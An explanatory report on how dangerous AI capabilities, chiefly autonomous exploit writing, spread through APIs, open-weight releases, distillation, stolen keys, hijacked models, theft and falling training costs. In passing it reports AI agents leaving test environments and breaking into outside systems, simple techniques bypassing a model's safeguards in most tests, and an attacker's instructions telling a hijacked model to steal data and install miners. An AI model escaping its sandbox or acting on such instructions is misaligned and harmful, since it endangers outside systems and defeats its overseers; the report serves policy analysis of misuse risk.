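# How fast dangerous AI capabilities spread, and why the first misuse may come from an unexpected actor

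## What it means for a dangerous capability to spread

A dangerous AI capability is anything an AI system can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm, such as guiding work on a pathogen. It spreads, or proliferates, when something that only a few companies' models can do comes within reach of many more people, some of whom will want to do harm with it. The best-documented of these capabilities is writing software exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of the flaw, for instance to read a stranger's files or take over a machine. In 2026 AI models began to write exploits for major software without human help, and within about five months the ability had spread from one company's laboratory to a model the public could download.

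### Laboratory, service, download

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs the code in web pages. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to work overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found in its own tests that the model could exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, in tasks that take professionals days. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave it to selected companies and open-source developers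 so that they could fix their software first. Giving a capable model first, or only, to vetted users is called managed access.

Carlini and colleagues add that nobody trained the model specifically to write exploits. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Every developer is pursuing these gains, so a rival could develop the same skill without stealing or copying anything.

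A capability reaches a wider public when a company sells it as a service. Customers send requests over the internet, and the model stays on machines that the company controls. Such a model is called closed, and its developer can monitor its use, refuse requests, ban users or withdraw it. Exploit writing was partly at this stage by June 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that models the company already sold to the public could also build exploits, though fewer than Mythos Preview, when its researchers turned the safeguards off. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organisations to register for their most exploit-capable models, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

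A dangerous capability can also spread when people download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever has the weights has the model. On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Publishing them made GLM-5.3 an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, concluded that the model could build complete exploits autonomously, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

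Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, reports tests of GLM-5.3 against six recent releases of Firefox. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six releases, for about $1,000 of computing each, and never refused. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, at a cost of around $100,000. The Firefox work also cost more than $100,000 when preliminary testing and building a realistic test environment are included, so an attacker starting from nothing would still need some money and patience.

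Publishing weights is permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what the developer gives up: the means to detect and disrupt misuse, to improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, to choose who has access and to withdraw the model. A model's training to decline harmful requests survives the release, but people who hold the weights can often undo it easily. In return, users get a model that they can run in private and adapt to their own work, and that no provider can change under them. (Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. As Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, an open-source release should also include enough information and code for outsiders to study the system. For misuse the weights are usually enough.)

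Exploit writing spread without Anthropic having to release anything, because the ability also appeared in a model from a company in another country. The stages can also be short. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its newest model as a paid service in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4, less than two weeks later (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*).

### Uplift, and who gets it

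A capability matters for misuse only to the extent that it gives someone something they lacked. This is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than with existing means, such as a search engine or a textbook. Researchers measure uplift by comparing groups of people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a comparison in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models, the most capable at the time, as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a large effect, but it was measured on written plans, and carrying out a plan in a laboratory is a separate hurdle.

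Uplift depends on the user's existing skill and on what else the attack requires. The Anthropic engineers who woke up to a working exploit gained an ability they did not have, whereas a professional exploit writer would mainly have gained time. Anthropic's study of exploits notes that writing the exploit used to be the step with the greatest shortage of skilled people, but that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time and resources. An attacker who is stuck on one of those steps gets less help from a model that only writes exploits.

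It is common to sort possible misusers into actor classes, groups that one can treat together because their means and motives are roughly alike:

- states, whose intelligence and military services can already do much of this without AI and can buy or steal what they lack;
- criminal groups, which mostly want money;
- insiders, who abuse access that their job gives them, whether at an AI company or at the organisation under attack;
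- lone individuals, by far the most numerous, with the least help and the widest range of motives;
- AI agents acting without instruction, meaning models that use tools over many steps and do harm that nobody asked for.

The kinds of attacker overlap. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, describes quasi-state hacking campaigns and a black market of access brokers, payment channels and cyber-weapons sellers that supports several kinds of attacker at once. AI agents came to count as attackers only recently, after OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases in the summer of 2026 of agents leaving their test environments and breaking into outside systems. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article, recounts these incidents alongside the launch of GLM-5.3.

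Which classes of actor can use a dangerous capability depends on how far it has spread. While it is still in the laboratory, it is available to the developer's staff and partners, the AI agents running there, and thieves skilled enough to break in, who are mostly states. Once the developer offers it as a public service, anyone who can get past the safeguards can use it too. If people can download the model, the safeguards hardly matter, and the remaining limits are computing power and know-how. The classes also differ in propensity (the chance per year that a member tries to cause a given kind of harm), which nobody measures well.

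### A moving frontier and a fixed level

A government that wants to keep malicious actors from using AI to write exploits could regulate the most capable models, or every model that can write exploits. In April 2026, the two rules would have covered nearly the same few models. By that autumn, only the second would have covered GLM-5.3, which could write exploits but was behind the best closed models.

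In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two aims. A frontier target follows whatever model is currently the best. A fixed-capability target is an absolute level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. The best model costs more to train each year, so few organisations can build one and a regulator can know them all. But better chips and training methods make it cheaper over time to match a level that somebody has already reached. Toner estimates that often only a couple of years pass between a task needing a world-class computing cluster and the same task running on a high-end gaming chip.

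Efforts to prevent misuse usually target a fixed level of capability, because a model that can help a novice to engineer smallpox doesn't become safer when fifty better models exist. How well chip export controls work depends heavily on what they target. Toner thinks they are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the clusters of perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips that frontier training requires.

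She compares AI to nuclear technology in an imaginary world where a small bomb needs less uranium, and less enrichment, as technology advances. At first, inspectors could watch only large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed this way. The comparison understates the danger of AI in one respect, since every bomb-maker in that world must still gather uranium, whereas any number of people can use one published set of weights. It also overstates the danger, because a bomb is a finished weapon and an exploit-writing model supplies one part of an attack.

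*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controls set at an absolute level of capability would fall on more and more small actors, and perhaps someday on individual citizens, which it calls impractical and undesirable. Controls set relative to the best models may stay feasible for longer.

Some people argue that the frontier is what matters for misuse. If defenders always have the better model, they can find and fix flaws before attackers with an older model find them. Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. Software is probably the best case, because each repair to a browser raises the skill needed to break into it. All of Epoch's attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on one unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it. The "fixed" level of capability needed for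 an attack therefore rises over time in hacking. It rises much more slowly for pathogens, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a browser update.

### Available, used, and by whom

People who argue about proliferation often conflate when a capability becomes available, when someone uses it for harm, and who that someone is. Bernardi and colleagues describe a causal chain that helps separate these questions. Somebody develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it harmfully, that use causes some initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write personalised phishing emails, gets into an arms manufacturer's systems and sells what is there to a foreign state. The chain can break at any link, and a capability can remain available for a long time without anyone using it for harm.

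Availability is the easiest of the three to measure, but even it has no single date. American and British government testers examined Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it never took full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average. Yet in a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. NIST, the American standards agency, puts the best US models at 28.5 steps and the previous open-weight leader at 11. Whether hacking ability was "available" that July therefore depends on the test. Estimates of the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to reach a closed model's level, also depend on the measure used. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives one such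 estimate.

Harmful use may not follow soon after a dangerous capability spreads. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was little public evidence of much having changed. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which people online named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. I would not conclude much from either the month of little visible change or the disclosures and reported hacks that followed.

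 A month is a short time, and part of any rise in disclosures comes from defenders who find flaws in order to fix them.

It is even harder to tell who misused a capability. In late October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicion that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert points out that the crypto industry has a very long history of hacks, which makes it a poor indicator of new harm from AI. From the outside, a theft by a state, a gang or one person with a downloaded model can look much the same. As a capability becomes more widely available, more actors could misuse it, and it remains hard to predict which of them will do so first.

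### Where the concern came from

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how attackers could use AI against digital, physical and political security. One of its central forecasts was that as AI took over work that used to need human labour and expertise, attacks would get cheaper and more people would be able to carry them out. At the time, language models could barely write a coherent page.

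In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown provided a mechanism for the forecast when they observed that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance had been falling for a decade. Bernardi and colleagues, who build on that work, cite GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. The debate then turned to how long restrictions could last. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building safeguards into models to keep catastrophic capabilities from terrorists. Toner replied that this would be ineffective and bad for freedom as an indefinite policy. She argued that it is better to use the delay before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it.

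Mythos Preview brought the dispute to a wider public in April 2026. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. Lambert, who collected such statements, thinks many of them were exaggerated, and wrote that even an accidental open release in April would have looked more like an acceleration than a step change in risk. Saxe saw the emergency in GLM-5.2 instead, a weaker model that hackers could run in private. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and critics reply that safeguards are harder to enforce once a model has been downloaded.

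Moonshot tried a compromise in October, announcing that it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in a December test on three new simulated networks, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June and was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

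## The routes by which a capability reaches new users

A developer can spread a dangerous capability on purpose, by selling access to a model or publishing its weights. It can also spread without the developer's consent. A rival can train on the model's answers, a thief can steal a password or the weights themselves, another company can develop the same capability on its own, and anyone can improve a model that is already public.

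### Ordinary access, stolen keys and hijacked services

The simplest way to get a capability is to open an account. The customer of a closed model gets answers rather than the model, pays a subscription or a fee per request, and can start within minutes. The developer's safeguards apply, but opening an account takes no skill, so every class of actor can do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, by suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the models in Anthropic's ordinary range. The more capable Fable and Mythos models turned up in only one case, an attempt at distillation. (Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed.)

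Many attackers use somebody else's account. Programs reach a closed model with an API key, a string of characters that works as a password and identifies the account to bill. Companies accidentally leave keys in public code, phone apps and websites, where criminals search for them. A thief can resell the key or use it at the owner's expense, and the activity looks like the owner's. According to Anthropic, one French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters found AI keys inside the companies they broke into and switched to using those keys for their own attacks. They used one key for about three weeks.

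Others look for models that somebody has left open to the internet, a practice that security researchers call LLMjacking. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were probes or attempts to use stolen keys, so the total shows how widespread the search for free models is but is weak evidence of how many attacks succeed. One group sent the decoy its full instructions, which told the model to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

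This kind of access is the easiest to take back. The developer can ban an account and the owner can cancel a stolen key, although the person using it can return with another one. Resellers make enforcement harder because they put many customers behind one account. Somebody used one Claude account to draft a research proposal on the virus family that includes smallpox, and Anthropic found that the account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. If the hijacked model is an open-weight model on a company's own server, no developer is monitoring its use, and the company has to notice the intrusion itself.

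### Publishing the weights

Publishing the weights gives new users the model itself. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion parameters according to its model card, so at one byte per parameter the download is about 750 gigabytes. The download is free and takes hours on a good connection. Running the model is harder, because 750 gigabytes is far more memory than a personal computer normally has. A criminal group can rent suitable machines, but a lone individual is more likely to try one of the 37 compressed versions other people have posted, or to pay a company that hosts open-weight models.

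Hosting is already a large business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A host can monitor and ban customers much as a closed developer can, but a banned customer can move to another host or rent a machine that nobody monitors. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle over time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

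The page for GLM-5.3 recorded 410,074 downloads in a month. This figure counts downloads rather than people, and it doesn't show what anyone did with the model. Z.ai could delete the page, but that wouldn't remove the copies already downloaded.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer writes a large set of prompts, collects the stronger model's responses, filters them and trains its own model to produce similar text. The most valuable part of a response is often the reasoning the model works through before it answers. Developers of closed models usually hide or summarise this reasoning, so distillers look for ways to make the model write it out.

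AI companies routinely use this method to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to rivals doing it secretly, through false accounts and from countries where it does not sell Claude. It first published figures on this in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In June it wrote to two US senators about the Chinese company Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September it reported on larger campaigns. An exchange here is one request and Claude's response to it.

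| Developer | Period in Anthropic's account | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
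| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so their figures cannot be added together. Some of the exchanges were also not distillation in the usual sense. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cautions that the figures are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. The figures also leave out whatever the same developers took from OpenAI, Google and others.

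Extraction can start soon after a model comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Bans didn't stop these campaigns for long, because the developers bought access from proxy services that replaced each banned account with a new one. Anthropic found one such service running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

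It is much less clear how far distillation shortens the capability lag, and nobody has published a credible estimate of how many months it saves. Three American security agencies make the strongest claim. In a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and say it makes their development significantly faster and cheaper. The agencies don't say by how much, and some of their details are hard to accept. For example, they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, although both came out later that year.

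They also state that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 likely had no effect on Kimi K3, because there was too little time between the two releases. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 by mid-July, which left about five weeks to collect the data, train on it and release the result. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable-class model, apparently an attempt by Z.ai. Lambert's argument seems stronger.

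Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to measuring how well distillation works. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 71.5%. Distillation therefore transfers some skills much better than others. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the computing needed across a broad range of tasks several-fold. That would narrow the gap for a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing, but probably not close it.

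The sceptics accept that distillation works. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens through the exchanges reported in February, enough to improve a model meaningfully. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. Lambert still doubts that distillation is crucial, because the best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The attempts have to be the model's own, so a developer cannot simply buy them from a rival. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also calls the effect oversold. A different newsletter, Interconnected, predicts that a complete cut-off would be "a temporary setback for some labs",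 mostly the independent ones.

By SCSP's reading of an index that combines many benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from about 3 points to about 9 during 2025, while the alleged extraction was under way. The gap might have grown more without distillation, so the overall record doesn't show whether distillation helped Chinese models keep up.

The dispute about overall ability matters less for misuse. Epoch AI expects much bigger savings for a developer who wants one narrow capability, and Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a model moves into a new domain. Exploit writing could be one such domain. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers made hacking puzzles from public vulnerability data and collected solutions from another American company's top model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. They had tried Fable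 first but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. It is unclear how much the collected solutions added to GLM-5.3. Distillation does not transfer the teacher's safeguards, and Anthropic found in its own research that it can help a model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects.

Distillation requires a training team, computing power and a model worth improving, so it directly serves AI developers and the states that can enlist their help. Criminals and individuals benefit when the developer sells or publishes the resulting model. A provider can block a rival from collecting more of its model's answers but cannot retrieve those already saved.

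### Theft, leaks and unauthorised access

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but outsiders gained access on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes how a small group in a private Discord channel found the model by guessing its web address. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group based its guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

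About two weeks after the launch, the group reportedly still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The break-in required inside knowledge but very little money. The group could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could end the access once it knew where to look. This is worrying because managed access depends on the security of every partner and contractor, and their number grows as more defenders get the model.

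According to Anthropic, a financially motivated, Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel booking and financial companies turned to the AI industry. After stealing API keys from one AI vendor's testing system, the criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen attempts to reach it failed.

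Theft of the weights is more serious, since it gives the thief everything a public release would have provided. The best-known leak was in 2023, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum a week after Meta had announced it for approved researchers only. Stealing the weights of a frontier model means moving hundreds of gigabytes or more out of a guarded network, which favours states and insiders. Both would have good reason to keep quiet, and a state might use a stolen model for years without passing it to anyone, so the public record is a poor guide to how often weights are stolen.

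### Independent development

Another developer can also reach the same capability by training its own model. Even without the first developer's files, it knows the capability is possible, and it can use published research and hire people who know more. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran once one person had done it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, several companies followed with their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing.

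Training time limits how fast a developer can catch up. Even one that knew exactly what to do would need a new training run, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months, and in practice it must first find out what works. Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless find that open-weight developers have caught up about twice as fast with each generation of models.

A rival can catch up in general ability and still lack a particular dangerous skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best public American ones on key benchmarks. But in Z.ai's comparison on ExploitGym, a test of 869 exploit-writing tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 70 within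 six hours, while the best closed model solved 293. Amodei's estimate may have been about right for hacking at the time.

This is the most expensive route. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two serious competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Only well-funded companies and states can take this route, but the first developer cannot stop them. Any restriction has to come from the second developer or its government.

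### Improving a model that is already public

A published model can become more dangerous after its release. Developers first train a base model on a huge amount of text, then train it further on examples and practice tasks, which is called post-training. Z.ai states in its model card that *GLM-5.3* uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training". On ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, GLM-5.2 solved 29 tasks within two hours and GLM-5.3 solved 105. On ExploitBench, another test of exploit writing, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The ability to find vulnerabilities improved much less, from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym. Z.ai wrote that the cyber capability had developed faster than it expected.

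Anyone who tested GLM-5.2 before its release would have badly underestimated what the same base could do after more training. A dangerous capability can therefore appear in a model family that people had judged safe to release, when the earlier weights are already public. Testers can partly allow for this by training a model further before they judge it, but they have to guess how much effort a later developer will put in.

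Producing GLM-5.3 took more than access to GLM-5.2. Z.ai also used its own staff, computing and training data and, if Anthropic is right, help from American models. Outsiders have mostly compressed GLM-5.3, which is simpler than training it further. Its page lists 37 compressed versions and only three that somebody trained further, though people can train a model without posting it.

A better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps, requires no model training. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had organised AI agents to carry out attacks largely on their own. By September 2026 it had found every class of actor it investigated working this way, and anyone could download frameworks that reproduced much of the method. In a separate study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026,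 Anthropic concluded that orchestration had replaced technical skill as the factor separating high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The sample includes only people who were caught, so it probably misses the most careful attackers. Still, a good scaffold seems to spread more easily than the expertise it replaces. The developer of a closed model can ban accounts that run a scaffold, but their users can often run the same software with an open-weight model instead.

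### The routes side by side

A capability can spread by several routes in turn. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability through further training, possibly with some distillation, and the public got access to it when Z.ai released the weights.

| Route | What the new user gets | Speed | Cost | Who can use it directly | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account, stolen key or hijacked service | Answers, usually with safeguards | Minutes | Subscription or fees, which the victim pays in a theft | Every actor class | Yes, but users return with new accounts |
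| Published weights | The whole model, with removable safeguards | Hours after release | Free download, plus hardware or hosting | Anyone who can run it or pay a host | No |
| Distillation | Part of a stronger model's ability, without its safeguards | Days or weeks to collect data, then training | Access fees, false accounts and a training run | AI developers, and states through them | Providers can block new collection only |
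| Unauthorised access to a restricted model | Use of the model | The day of launch for Mythos Preview | Little money, but inside knowledge | Insiders and people they help | Yes, once the developer finds it |
| Stolen or leaked weights | The whole model | About a week for LLaMA | High skill or an insider's help | Mainly states and insiders, or anyone if the thief publishes | No |
| Independent development | The same ability in another model | Months | The highest of all | Well-funded companies and states | Not by the first developer |
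| Further training of a public model | New ability in weights already held | Depends on the skill and the team | Data, staff and computing | AI developers and capable groups | No, once the result is public |
| Better scaffold | More use of the ability a model already has | As fast as people can install it | Ordinary programming, or a free download | Anyone able to run the software | Only on closed models, through bans |

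## Why a given capability keeps getting cheaper

Independent development is the most expensive way to get a capability, but it gets cheaper every year. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. These figures come from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which models how capabilities spread when every actor trains its own AI from scratch and nobody publishes, sells or steals anything. In the model, capabilities still spread because training keeps getting cheaper.

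### Two functions, two effects

A developer spends i dollars on computing power for a training run. Hardware price-performance, written f_h, converts the dollars into a compute budget b, the number of arithmetic operations the developer can afford. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Substituting one formula into the other gives p = f_a(f_h(i)). Pilz and colleagues call the combined function, f_c, compute investment efficiency. Performance here is something the developer can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing a working exploit. The paper assumes that a capability appears once performance passes some threshold.

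Both functions rise over time. Better chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation, so f_c(i) is higher next year than this year for any i. A developer who spends the same sum again therefore gets a better model, which is the performance effect. Because performance also rises with spending, a developer who only wants this year's performance can spend less next year, which is the access effect.

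The paper describes three kinds of actor. Large compute investors, such as OpenAI, spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as small AI companies, can pay for a significant training run but don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, small collaborations and academic groups. At the start, none of them can afford a model with some Capability X. Their budgets stay the same, but as efficiency improves, the large investor gets X first, then the secondary actor, and eventually an individual can train a model with X at home or on rented machines.

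In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz add a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor already has by the time the secondary actor reaches X.

### How long the wait is

The paper's historical rates are enough for a rough calculation. Hardware price-performance doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.41 a year. The compute needed for a fixed accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of 2.52 a year. Multiplied together, they make a given level of performance about 3.6 times cheaper each year. A capability that first costs $100 million would cost $28 million a year later, $8 million after two years and $1 million after about 3.6 years. (The ImageNet prices above fell 200-fold in four years, or 3.8-fold a year, so the two rates fit the example well.)

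If the price of a capability falls by a factor of r each year, an actor with 1/G of the pioneer's budget has to wait log G / log r years to afford it. Doubling the follower's budget shortens the wait by the same amount whether the follower is rich or poor.

These rates are old, and the algorithmic one comes from image recognition. The hardware rate has barely changed. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

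Estimates of software progress vary far more. Several well-known ones are 3× to 4× a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes how closely they agree. I don't think the agreement means much, because one figure covers the first stage of training, another covers the cost of running models, and a third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive. Newer estimates that include some post-training tend to be higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews them and guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho adds that this guess might change from day to day.

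The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year. The most direct way to measure the rate is to pick a benchmark score, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports falls of 2× to 400× a year using this method, with a median around 10×, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied it to models from 2023 to 2025 and found a median of 16× a year across score levels and a weighted average of about 60×. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

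A critic replied that the result was mostly due to two models known for using too much compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and got 44× and 16×, and the critic conceded the point. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the benchmarks. Their forecasts for one score level ended up close, with Scher expecting the compute needed to fall 20-fold over the next year and the critic expecting about 13-fold.

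The relevant measure here is how cheaply followers can reach a level that somebody has already reached. Scher calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from how much algorithmic improvements help the leader, which is harder to measure. The table applies several estimates to a capability that first cost $100 million. The first row uses the paper's own hardware rate, and the others use 49% a year.

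| Software estimate | Compute needed falls each year by | Cost falls each year by | Cost after seven months | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, historical rate | 2.5× | 3.6× | $48 million | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 3× | $53 million | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 15× | $21 million | 1.7 | 3.4 |
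| Scher, overall view | 20× | 30× | $14 million | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 75× | $8 million | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. After seven months of falling prices, a rival would still have to pay roughly $8 million to $53 million, which is affordable for a company or a state but not for a lone individual. At the best-guess rate, an actor with $1 million would have to wait 20 months, and one with $10,000 over three years. So falling training costs alone can't explain why the public gets a capability within months. Some well-funded developer has to spend heavily and then sell or publish the result. There are many such developers. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 count in which 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

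Copying makes the compute needed for a given capability fall even faster. At the best-guess rate, a tenfold fall should take a year. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, probably with about a tenth of the training compute, though Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess.

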